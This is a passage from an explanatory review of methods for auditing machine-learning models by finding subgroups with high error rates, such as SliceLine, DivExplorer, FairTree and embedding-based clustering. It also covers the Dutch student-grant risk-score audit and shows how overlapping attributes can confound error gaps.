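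SliceLine can search exhaustively because it discards many rules without checking them. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove people, so the number of members and the number of errors can't increase. By default, SliceLine also ignores subgroups with fewer than 32 members or less than 1% of the data. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people are teachers and the model is wrong about 5 of them. The worst possible subgroup of teachers would have 32 members and all 5 errors, and its score at α = 0.95 would be −0.48. SliceLine can therefore drop every rule that contains "teacher" without any further counting.

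This makes the search fast. On nearly the same census data as Slice Finder (32,561 people), SliceLine took 5.6 seconds for rules with up to three conditions and at most 68 seconds without that limit. Chung and colleagues reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder, though on different hardware. The largest test, on 192 million rows of online advertising data, took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Only 209 of the 75.6 million attribute values in that dataset were common enough to meet the minimum size. Discarding rules works less well when attributes are strongly correlated, because long rules then still cover many people. On three of the datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions.

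SliceLine has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because each subgroup must meet a minimum size and a person inspects the results. Their argument is reasonable for a dataset with millions of rows, where a 1% minimum is tens of thousands of people, but not for one with a few hundred rows. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm later adapted the method to datasets that change between audits in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*.

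### Listing every common combination

Another approach is to calculate the error rate of every subgroup above a certain size and pick out the interesting ones afterwards. DivExplorer, the tool presented in *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021), does this with algorithms for frequent pattern mining, which shops use to find products that customers often buy together. Adding an attribute to a combination can't make the subgroup larger, so once a subgroup falls below the minimum size, the algorithm can skip every longer combination that contains the same attributes. It adds up the model's errors in each subgroup while counting the members.

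The method calculates each subgroup's divergence, which is its error rate minus the overall error rate. The user chooses which errors to count. For false positives, the calculation includes only people whose true answer is "no", and each gets a 1 if the model predicted "yes" and a 0 otherwise. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that the method can process 100,000 combinations in about a dozen seconds.

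One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. With the threshold they used, it had a false positive rate of 9% and a false negative rate of 70%. For men under 25 with more than three earlier offences, the false positive rate was 68%, a divergence of 59 percentage points. This subgroup made up about 2% of the data, a little over 100 people. Its false positive rate is based on fewer people than that, since only those who did not reoffend can be false positives. A minimum subgroup size therefore does not guarantee a minimum number of cases for calculating the error rate.

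The three subgroups with the highest false negative rates all consisted of people over 45 facing a minor charge. One was limited to white people, another to people with no earlier offences, and the third to people with one to three. COMPAS missed everyone in these subgroups who went on to reoffend, so all three had a false negative rate of 100% and the same divergence, 30.2 points. Divergence can't distinguish between subgroups with the same rate, and it doesn't take their size into account.

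The same paper extends divergence to rankings. The user assigns each position a value, for instance 1 for each of the top 100 applicants and 0 for the rest, and the method compares each subgroup's average value with the overall average. In records of 21,791 American law students, Black men with low entrance exam scores had first-year grades 1.03 below the average on a standardised scale, the largest shortfall of any subgroup. If employers saw students in order of their grades, these men would also benefit least. This difference in outcomes does not show that any model misjudged them. To find errors in a ranking, an auditor would need to know where each person should have ranked. Pastor and colleagues can also divide a subgroup's divergence among its attributes, using a method from game theory.

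Listing every subgroup solves the problem with Slice Finder's stopping rule. Pastor and colleagues point out that a subgroup's error rate doesn't determine the rates of smaller groups inside it, so a search should not stop at the first subgroup with high error. But someone then has to read a list that may contain thousands of overlapping subgroups.

### Searching by how well the model ranks people

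Error rates depend on a threshold. If a model gives each patient a risk score, one hospital may treat everyone above 0.5 and another everyone above 0.2, and they will see different errors. SubROC, the method of Siegl and colleagues, avoids the choice by measuring how well the scores put people in order. Its main measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 and random scores have 0.5. The method rates a subgroup as follows:

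score = size^α × balance^β × (overall AUC − AUC in subgroup)

Balance is the number of people in the less common class divided by the number in the more common one. The user sets α and β, and α has a different role here than in SliceLine.

Without these two factors, the search mostly returns tiny subgroups. On a census dataset with 48,842 people, the five highest-scoring subgroups had an average of 27 members, and none passed the significance test. With both weights set to 1, the average was 6,492, and 77 of the top 100 subgroups passed. However, the average drop in AUC was only 0.06, compared with 0.92 without the weights, and the subgroups contained about half the people in the part of the data that Siegl and colleagues searched. Weighting by size makes the results more reliable, but it also makes the search less likely to find small groups for which the model performs badly, which are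 the groups most likely to be missed in an overall accuracy figure.

SubROC saves time by calculating the worst AUC that any smaller group inside a subgroup could have, and skipping the subgroup if even that wouldn't make the list. On a larger census dataset of 199,523 people, this shortened the search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes with both weights at 0, the setting that produces tiny subgroups. With both at 1, the search was 6.4 times faster, and with both at 0.1 it was no faster.

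To test whether SubROC finds known faults, Siegl and colleagues picked a subgroup of 54 people and reversed the order of their scores, which lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. Using ROC AUC, the full method ranked this subgroup first under all three weightings they tried, while the version without the additional features missed it. Searches using two other measures of ranking quality also missed it. The success is encouraging because the subgroup was so small, but real models rarely have such an extreme fault. An AUC of 0.10 means the model is nearly always wrong about which of two people has the condition.

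The method also needs a lot of data. When the part of a dataset being searched had fewer than 2,500 people, almost no subgroups passed the significance test. The Notre Dame data would leave about 50 students in each of the four parts.

A subgroup's ROC AUC also doesn't change if a model overestimates the risk of everyone in the subgroup by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. A hospital that treats patients above a fixed risk threshold would still treat too many of them.

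### Searching without dividing numbers into ranges

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) proposes a method that detects this kind of shift. The method comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. Researchers in that field check whether a test question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, and they can do this for age and other continuous attributes without first sorting people into ranges.

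FairTree starts from the residual, the predicted value minus the true one. To check whether residuals vary with age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest, subtracts the average residual from each person's residual, and adds up the results one person at a time. If age makes no difference, the running total stays fairly close to zero. If the model's predictions are too high for young people, the total climbs until the age where the overestimation stops, and then falls back. FairTree divides the running total by the standard deviation of the residuals times the square root of the number of people. If the result exceeds 1.358 at any point, the connection with age is significant at the 5% level.

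Suppose the model overestimates the youngest 100 of 400 people by 0.3 on average and is right on average about the others. The overall average residual is 0.075. Subtracting this from each residual and adding up the results in order of age gives a total of 100 × (0.3 − 0.075) = 22.5 after the youngest 100. With a standard deviation of 0.52, the divisor is 0.52 × √400 = 10.4, and the result is 2.2. The total peaks at the age where the model's average error changes, so the peak also shows where to split the data.

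Debelak calls this the fluctuation test. A second version removes any shift in the average, then uses squared residuals to check whether predictions are more erratic for some people than for others. This separates bias from variance, which an error rate combines. An essay-scoring program might give every non-native speaker half a point too little (bias), or score some of them far too high and others far too low (variance). Debelak suggests that bias calls for changes to the model, and that variance often means there is too little good data on the group. For yes/no outcomes, though, a difference in variance need not be a fault, because even perfectly accurate probabilities leave larger residuals when they are near 50% than when they are near 0 or 100%.

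FairTree runs the tests for every attribute, splits the data at the most significant one and repeats the process in both halves, so the output is a tree. Debelak compared it with SliceLine on simulated essay scores. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the attributes behind the errors, with the weight α in SliceLine set to 0.9:

| Simulated situation | FairTree | SliceLine |
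|---|---|---|
| One yes/no attribute matters | 99% | 40% |
| Two attributes matter, one for bias and one for variance | 97% | 72% |
| Bias below the age of 15 | 100% | 2% |
| Bias for two of eight essay topics | 94% | 0% |
| Bias only for boys writing on one topic | 100% | 49% |
| Bias for one topic that girls or boys choose more often | 66% | 38% |
| Large bias for a minority of 10% | 93% | 5% |

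The comparison overstates SliceLine's weakness. At a weight of 0.6, which Debelak treats as the default, SliceLine found nothing in any simulation, and the formula for the minimum ratio explains why. The error of a subgroup with half the people must be at least 1.67 times the overall error. In the simulations with two equal groups that differed only in bias, the ratio never exceeded about 1.2, so more essays would not have helped. At a weight of 0.9, a minority of 10% needs a ratio of 2, but the simulated minority had a ratio of about 1.7. At 0.95, the value that Sagadeeva and Boehm mostly used, a ratio of 1.5 would have been enough for that minority.

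Most of the simulated faults were also biases, which FairTree measures directly. SliceLine received the squared errors, to which a bias of 0.2 adds only 0.04. When groups differed only in variance, SliceLine flagged an attribute in 99% of the simulations and FairTree in about 86%.

However, a higher weight would not prevent SliceLine from making false discoveries in small datasets. With 100 essays and no real difference between groups, it still flagged an attribute 94% of the time at a weight of 0.9, while FairTree did so 2% of the time. Sagadeeva and Boehm's argument that false discoveries are unlikely does not hold for a dataset this small, though Debelak had also lowered the minimum subgroup size to 10.

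FairTree has trouble with small groups too. In a sample of 500, it detected a bias of 0.25 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when the group had 50. It can also pick the wrong attribute. In the simulation where boys and girls preferred different topics and the program penalised one topic, FairTree identified sex as the relevant attribute in about a third of cases.

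Debelak then planted two faults in a model that predicts income from census data. One added 0.35 to the predictions for people under 25, and the other added random noise for people who work more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both in 22 milliseconds and correctly found nothing for a control attribute with shuffled values, but it misclassified both faults as a mixture of bias and variance. A slower version, which compares the data with thousands of random reshuffles, took 26 seconds and classified both correctly. When Debelak replaced the exact ages with ten-year ranges, FairTree placed the change at 35 instead of 25. SliceLine, which needs such ranges, returned men as its worst subgroup. This missed the planted faults but was not necessarily wrong, because Chung and colleagues had also found higher losses for men in a census model.

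DiffSub, the method in *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (Xu and Vreeken, 2026), also avoids fixed ranges, but it looks for the conditions under which two populations differ most. It adjusts the limits of each range gradually during the search. A typical rule combines an age between 36 and 63 with a cholesterol level between 235 and 500. If the outcome is the error indicator, DiffSub could find the conditions under which a model is much less accurate for women than for men with similar characteristics. It penalises subgroups in which other attributes still affect the outcome, so that those attributes are less likely to explain the difference.

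### What the searches miss

The methods differ most in how they treat numerical attributes and small groups:

| Method | Numerical attributes | Smallest subgroup in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder, lattice search | Ranges chosen beforehand | No minimum |
| Slice Finder, tree | Cut-offs chosen during the search | No minimum |
| SliceLine | Usually ten ranges of equal width | 1% of the data, and at least 32 people |
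| DivExplorer | Ranges chosen beforehand | About 100 people |
| SubROC | Ranges such as 20 to 30 | 20 people |
| FairTree, fluctuation test | Any cut-off | 10 people |

A low minimum group size lets the method consider small groups, but its ability to tell a real problem from chance still depends on the number of people in the group and the size of the error gap.

Trees can also miss a combination when neither attribute shows a gap on its own, a weakness the table doesn't show. In the first section's example of fairness gerrymandering, the error rate was 40% for Black women and white men and 10% for everyone else, but there was no gap by race or by sex. FairTree tests one attribute at a time, so if the biases follow the same pattern, it has no basis for a first split and never reaches the combination. The simulation with boys and one essay topic was easier because boys as a whole and that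 topic as a whole also had lower scores. A lattice search continues to pairs when single attributes show no gap. It would find Black women, whose effect size of 0.45 is just above the 0.4 that Chung and colleagues required. SliceLine at 0.95 would also find them, because their error rate is 1.6 times the overall rate and the minimum for a group that makes up a quarter of the population is 1.16 times.

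None of the methods can find a subgroup whose defining attribute is not in the data. If a face classifier fails on dark photographs and the table has no column for brightness, a search can at best find a recorded attribute that correlates with darkness. Sometimes the auditor can calculate the missing column. Aslam and colleagues did this in CIFA for two collections of face photographs that had labels for demographic attributes but not for picture conditions. They measured lighting by image brightness and picture quality by sharpness, and divided each into low, medium and high. They then combined these categories with demographic ones such as race and age, and calculated the accuracy of two gender classifiers for every combination above a minimum size.

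For these two collections, FairFace and UTKFace, combining the two kinds of attribute revealed much larger failures than picture conditions alone. For a third, CelebA, which came with labels for conditions such as blur, it did not. These are the results for the older of the two classifiers, a type of neural network called ResNet-50:

| Photo collection | Overall accuracy | Worst picture condition | Worst combination with demographic attributes |
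|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low quality) | 71.74% |
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright lighting) | 65.91% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blurry) | 91.43% |

The 65.91% accuracy may come from as few as 44 photographs, but it is very unlikely to be pure chance. If the classifier's true accuracy for that group were 92.34%, the probability of 15 or more mistakes in 44 photographs would be less than one in a million.

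The benefit of combining attributes is less clear. Aslam and colleagues don't give the accuracy for the worst purely demographic group, so we can't tell how much of the error an ordinary audit by race and age would have found. They also don't name the worst combinations, which makes the cause hard to investigate. The CelebA result shows that a list of combinations can miss a problem that a single attribute reveals. Accuracy on blurry photographs was 89.31%, which would be impossible if every combination had an accuracy of at least 91.43%, so either the combinations did not include blur or the worst ones were too small to count.

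Aslam and colleagues then tried six ways of retraining the classifiers and repeated the audit with the same groups. On UTKFace, giving more weight to rare groups raised ResNet-50's worst accuracy from 65.91% to 74.19%. A method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss narrowed the difference between overall and worst accuracy the most, from 26.4 to 16.7 points, partly because overall accuracy fell to 89.41%. On FairFace, one combination of methods lowered the worst accuracy from 71.74% to 68.57%. No method was best for all the collections and classifiers. Aslam and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may come from randomness in training.

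## Finding subgroups by clustering

A rule search needs a table of attributes and can only find groups described by a short combination of them. Clustering instead groups cases by their overall similarity. It also works for photographs and text, which may not come with a table, because a neural network can turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The auditor then compares the clusters' error rates and works out what the members of the worst cluster have in common.

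K-means is the best-known clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the program picks that many starting points. It assigns each case to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. K-means doesn't use the audited model's errors, so the clusters follow whichever attributes vary most. If a model fails on dark photographs, but the photographs differ mainly in their backgrounds, k-means will probably separate beaches from offices, and both clusters may have the same error rate.

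Error-aware clustering also uses the model's errors, or its predictions and the true answers, to form the groups. This makes it more likely to find a group with a high error rate, but that rate is weaker evidence because the algorithm selected cases partly for being errors. At the extreme, it would return everyone the model got wrong, a group that Kearns and colleagues dismissed as useless.

### The audit of Dutch student grants

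From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a risk score to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming a grant for those living away from their parents. The score was a fixed rule based mainly on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

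In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025; final version July 2026), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether clustering could have revealed the problem without data on anyone's origin. They knew what the clustering ought to find, because several of them work at Algorithm Audit, which had already found the disparity in 2023 using demographic statistics.

DUO added up points for age and distance from the parents, in some cases with a correction based on registration records, and multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from the parents had 65 points before the multiplication. With the factor of 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, this student scored 78 and was high risk. With the factor of 0.8 for university, the score was 52, below the threshold.

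The main analysis covers 214,599 students from 2014. Holstege and colleagues used 80% of them for clustering and kept the rest as held-out data. Their algorithm, hierarchical bias-aware clustering, comes from research on recommendation systems and works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the bias measure varies most, ignoring any cluster chosen before.
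3. Split it into two groups of students with similar attributes.
4. Keep the split if both groups reach a minimum size and at least one has an average bias as high as the original cluster's.
5. Go back to step 2.

The bias measure is 1 for students with a high risk score and 0 for everyone else, so it varies most in the cluster where the share of high-risk students is closest to 50%. The program splits a cluster using k-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data. The centre of a group is the most common value of each attribute instead of the average, and a student's distance from the centre depends on how many values differ.

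The second condition in step 4 never prevents a split, because if 20% of a cluster is high risk, the two parts can't both be below 20%. Only the minimum cluster size stops the splitting. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters best, so the search could not have found a group of fewer than 5,000.

This method is only partly bias-aware, because the measure determines which cluster to split but the attributes alone determine where to split it. Here the measure is the share of high-risk students, not the error rate. Holstege and colleagues chose it because European law on indirect discrimination concerns whether an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If one group made false claims more often, even a perfect score would flag more of its members. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students,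 so nobody knows whether the score was right about most of the others.

The algorithm returned three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
| High risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
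| Non-European background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

In the held-out data, 49.5% of the students in cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14.0% of the other students.

The last row of the table comes from a later comparison with figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The office supplied the number of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance, without releasing any individual's origin. All students with the same combination are in the same cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster.

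They repeated the analysis on 38,976 students from 2019. That year, most recipients were in vocational education because new students at universities and in higher professional education no longer qualified. This time they found two clusters. In one, 46% of the students were high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%.

The clusters with more high-risk students therefore had more students with a non-European background in both years. Attributes that raised the score were more common among these students, which is how indirect discrimination works. But the agreement between clusters and origin does not independently confirm the clustering, because the same three attributes determine the clusters, most of the risk score and the estimate of origin. In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues trained a model on outcomes unrelated to the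 attributes, and its predictions still often differed significantly between clusters. With only 160 combinations and a known formula, an auditor could have listed the risk score of every combination without clustering.

Cluster 3 is also a poor substitute for the group of students with a non-European background. The percentages in the table imply that it contained only about 35% of these students, while just over half were in cluster 2. Most students in cluster 3 (59%) had a Dutch or European background. The correlation between being in cluster 3 and having a non-European background is about 0.25.

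For the same reason, the difference between clusters does not show how large the difference by origin was. If background made no difference to a student's chance of being high risk within a cluster, 28% of students with a non-European background would be high risk, compared with 18% of the others. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, whereas clusters 1 and 3 differ by 47.

Without the figures on origin, an auditor would have learned only that the score often flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, which DUO had designed it to do. Someone would still have had to suspect a connection with migration. Age could have made that connection harder to see, because DUO gave younger students more points, but students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background. This kind of check is mostly available to auditors who have data on origin, and they can compare the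 groups directly without clustering.

### Clustering pictures and text by their embeddings

The first embedding methods for finding errors date from around 2020. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) took embeddings from the last layer of the audited model and searched them for the region with the highest average loss, subject to a minimum size. It then reduced the losses in that region and searched again. In a test on a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model always classified as negative because its training data were in English. The reviews with the highest individual losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a furious complaint with a five-star rating, so someone who read only those would have missed the problem with Spanish.

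Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used embeddings from CLIP, a network that learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP gives pictures and phrases comparable embeddings, so Domino can also suggest a name for a cluster by finding the phrase that best matches its pictures. It decides how well a picture belongs in a cluster by multiplying several quantities:

fit = cluster's share of the data × similarity of embedding × (share with the same true label × share with the same prediction)^γ

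When γ is 0, the clustering uses only the embeddings. A higher γ gives more weight to the kind of error. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the audited model missed, and it looks equally similar to the pictures in two clusters of the same size. In cluster A, 80% of the patients have a collapsed lung and the model predicted "no" for 70%. In cluster B, both figures are 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.56 for A and 0.25 for B, so at γ = 1 the probability that the X-ray belongs to cluster A is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.25), or 69%. At γ = 10, it is over 99.9%.

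*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* tests a simplified version of Domino on medical images. This version uses the model's predictions but not the true labels, so hospitals could form the clusters before they know the diagnoses. The researchers first added two artificial marks, a hospital tag and a set of bright lines, to chest X-rays, more often to those of patients with the disease. The clusters revealed the performance gaps caused by the tag, which were much larger than those caused by the lines and which an audit based on the lines alone missed.

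They then divided unaltered images into 15 clusters. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some clusters and around 90% in most. No group defined by recorded attributes such as sex and age had such low accuracy, and the clusters did not match those attributes. However, the researchers measured the difference between the best and worst groups, which tends to be larger among 15 clusters than between two sexes, even by chance alone.

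In a collection of skin photographs, one cluster contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model classified only about 5% of them correctly. At most 17 of the roughly 700 errors can be missed cancers, so the model must have classified nearly all the harmless lesions as malignant. Since the predictions helped to form the clusters, these lesions may have little in common except the false alarm. Any model for detecting a rare disease can have many false alarms among its positive predictions, and a clustering method that gives predictions a lot of weight will tend to group them together.

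Spectral clustering avoids this because it ignores predictions. It links each image to the ones most similar to it, then divides the network where there are few links. In *Uncovering Latent Subgroups*, Rahman and Ogbuokiri (2026) applied it to CLIP embeddings of chest X-rays. They chose the number of clusters using the eigengap, a jump in a series of numbers (eigenvalues) calculated from the network. For example, if the series starts 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.41, the jump after the third number suggests three clusters. The clusters they found were stable, and performance differed between them. They report that demographic comparisons missed these risks.

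### Tests with planted subgroups

Researchers test embedding methods on faults they have planted, as Chung and colleagues tested Slice Finder. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted faults in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made a type of case rare in the training data. In others, they created a misleading correlation, such as between birds and sky, or mislabeled some of the cases.

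They measured Precision@10. For each cluster, they took the ten cases that fitted it best and counted how many belonged to the planted group. The score is the share in the best-matching cluster, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. If there are several planted groups, the score is the average over them. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that most earlier studies measured precision and not recall because recall depends heavily on how one matches clusters to planted groups.

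Precision@10 can be high by chance when there are many clusters. If 30% of all cases belong to the planted group, ten random cases will include three of them on average, for a score of 0.3. But the best of 20 such sets will include nearly six on average, for a score of almost 0.6. The measure also leaves out the rest of the cluster.

Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the planted group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault. When the fault was a misleading correlation, Domino did worse than a simple method that only sorts cases by their true label and the model's prediction.

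*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores with a method for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict whether a picture shows certain concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use only those predictions to choose the final answer. For the pictures that the model got wrong, CB-SLICE finds the concepts that would change the model's answers most. It clusters the pictures by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. It then names each cluster after the concepts that affect membership most.

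The table gives Precision@10 for concept bottleneck models whose two stages Konforti and colleagues trained one after the other. GEORGE is an older method that clusters each class separately:

| Dataset and planted groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
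| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MNIST-Sum: two rare types of digit pair | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The low scores for k-means show that clustering finds little when it doesn't use the model's errors. Spotlight uses the model's losses, but Konforti and colleagues think a high loss alone doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. Similar Precision@10 scores can also hide large differences between whole clusters. On Waterbirds, Domino scored only slightly lower than CB-SLICE, but on average just 17% of its whole matching cluster belonged to the planted group, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

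Part of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. Planted groups are more common among errors than among all cases, so even a random selection of errors would score higher than a random selection of cases. Comparing CB-SLICE with k-means run on the errors alone would show how much the rest of the method adds.

Clustering only errors also gives every cluster an error rate of 100%, so the auditor must find similar cases that the model got right to learn the real rate. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone does not explain its mistakes. CB-SLICE's description of one cluster showed that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for some land birds, which is a better clue because 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

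Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that even methods that aren't restricted to errors can exaggerate a problem in this way. If a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a method could return only the other 10%, making it seem that the model always fails on such pictures.

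Plumb and colleagues also built a stricter test, SpotCheck, which uses computer-generated pictures of shapes. A model learns to recognise squares, but the training labels are wrong for certain combinations, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. Because they control everything in the pictures, they know all the groups for which the model fails and can measure how much of each group a method finds and how many of its clusters are false discoveries. This is impossible with ordinary photographs. The disadvantage is that simple shapes are much easier to describe than the differences between real people or scans.

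### Comparing two language models

Text often has no single right answer, so Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, looked for contexts in which one language model predicts the next word better than another. They took about 80 million words from books, websites, code and other sources, and described each word by 768 numbers from an embedding and the probability each model gave it.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on these descriptions instead of clustering them. This network represents each description as a sum of about 50 features out of 3,000, so a word can belong to several groups rather than only one, as in k-means. For each feature, they examined up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly and kept the feature only if the two models gave those words clearly different probabilities. A third language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then described what the words had in common,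 and Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded descriptions that didn't fit.

One comparison was between the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and the same model after additional training for chat. The chat version was worse at predicting text overall but better in 17 of the 26 groups found, including "were" in phrases like "if you were". Llama 2 and OLMo 2, a model from a different developer, were almost equally good overall, but comparing them produced the most groups, many of which involved tabs, spaces and quotation marks.

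Tjuatja and Neubig did not plant known differences between models, so they could not measure how many real differences the method finds. They also checked whether the groups predict what the models write. They tested eight words or symbols that one of two larger models was expected to produce more often than the other, and six showed a significant difference in the expected direction.

### Choices that change the clusters

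The number of clusters affects which problems an auditor can see. In the first section's example, the error rate was 30% for 100 rural people and 5% for everyone else. With few clusters, the rural people might be grouped with 200 others, and that cluster's error rate would be only 13%. With many small clusters, some will have high error rates by chance, so the auditor needs to test them on held-out data. d'Eon and colleagues had a similar difficulty choosing the size of their regions. They tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and found that the smallest regions had no visible theme and the largest were too mixed. They settled on 2% for pictures and 5% for other data.

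Konforti and colleagues suggest adding clusters until the measure that CB-SLICE minimises stops improving. On MNIST-Sum, it stopped improving between five and ten clusters, about where the scores for finding planted groups also levelled off. They show this on only one dataset, which is artificial.

The scale of each attribute also matters. If an auditor clusters people by age in years and income in euros, k-means will treat a difference of €100 as larger than a difference of 40 years. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation prevents this, but it gives irrelevant attributes the same weight as relevant ones. Clustering can also ignore the order of categories. In the Dutch audit, it treated the distance bands as unordered, so a student who lived less than a kilometre from home was just as different from one who lived 1.5 kilometres away as from one who lived 200 kilometres away.

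Error-aware methods also require choosing how much weight to give the errors. Tjuatja and Neubig gave the two probabilities 70% of the total weight because the 768 other numbers would otherwise have outweighed them. In a smaller test at 90%, three-fifths of the features never became active, and the remaining groups often contained words with large differences in probability but little similarity in meaning.

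Results can also change between runs because many of these algorithms start from random values. Tjuatja and Neubig found partly different groups when they changed the starting values, and suggest combining the results of several runs. Holstege and colleagues used a fixed starting procedure, which makes an audit repeatable, but the clusters might still change if a few students were missing. An auditor can check this by repeating the clustering on random parts of the data and counting how often the same people are grouped together.

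### Working out what a cluster's members share

A cluster is of little use if nobody can describe it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can describe clusters. They showed groups of pictures to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. The groups came from Domino, from PlaneSpot, a clustering method by Plumb and colleagues, or from a random selection of the model's errors. Three participants described each group. Johnson and colleagues then collected pictures that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy for that object in general.

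By this standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The result for random errors shows that people can often guess what makes a picture difficult without any clustering. These figures exclude about a quarter of the descriptions because too few pictures matched them.

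All three participants agreed on the description of only a quarter of the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot. One they agreed on was "broccoli on pizza". Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a cluster had a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a cluster fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of clusters. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the methods select the failures within a group, as in the zebra example.

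Automatic descriptions can be wrong too. Konforti and colleagues give the example of a cluster of women whom a model had misclassified as men and Domino described as "man". Whether a person or a tool writes the description, the auditor has to find other cases that match it and calculate their error rate. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools should also show users counterexamples, such as pictures that fit the description but that the model got right.

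## When subgroups overlap: which attribute goes with the errors

The members of a subgroup with a high error rate usually share several attributes, and the errors may go with only one of them. If mostly the same people have another attribute, that attribute will also show a gap in error rates.

Suppose an auditor has data on 1,000 people, of whom 300 have a low income, 300 have few contacts and 240 have both. The audited model is wrong about 40% of people with few contacts and 20% of everyone else, whatever their income:

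| | Few contacts | More contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 240 people, 96 errors (40%) | 60 people, 12 errors (20%) | 300 people, 108 errors (36.0%) |
| Higher income | 60 people, 24 errors (40%) | 640 people, 128 errors (20%) | 700 people, 152 errors (21.7%) |
| Total | 300 people, 120 errors (40%) | 700 people, 140 errors (20%) | 1,000 people, 260 errors (26%) |

An audit by income alone would find a gap of 14.3 points, although income makes no difference to the errors. The gap arises because 80% of low-income people have few contacts, compared with 8.6% of the others:

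income gap = contacts gap × difference between these shares = 20 × (0.80 − 0.086) = 14.3 points

When two groups are the same size, as here, the difference between the shares equals phi:

φ = (240 × 640 − 60 × 60) / √(300 × 700 × 300 × 700) = 150,000 / 210,000 = 0.71

When the sizes differ, the difference between the shares can be larger than phi. In the first section's table of 200 students, phi was 0.30, but the difference between the shares was 0.40. If a model's error rate depended only on ethnicity, and the gap by ethnicity was 20 points, there would still be an 8-point gap by parents' education (0.40 × 20).

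### Comparing people who differ in only one attribute

To remove the part of the income gap that comes from differences in contacts, the auditor compares people with different incomes but similar numbers of contacts. The error rate is 40% for both income groups among people with few contacts, and 20% for both among people with more. The adjusted income gap is therefore zero, while the contacts gap is still 20 points within each income group.

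The model is still wrong about 36% of low-income people, even though the adjusted gap is zero. A gap of zero means only that once the auditor knows a person's number of contacts, also knowing their income doesn't help predict whether the model is wrong about them.

The adjusted comparison is also less precise, because it depends on the two cells with only 60 people. If the model had been wrong about 18 instead of 24 of the people with few contacts and a higher income, their error rate would be 30%, and an income gap of 10 points would appear among people with few contacts. These two cells are the only ones that can distinguish between the possible explanations:

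| What goes with the errors | Few contacts, higher income (60 people) | Low income, more contacts (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
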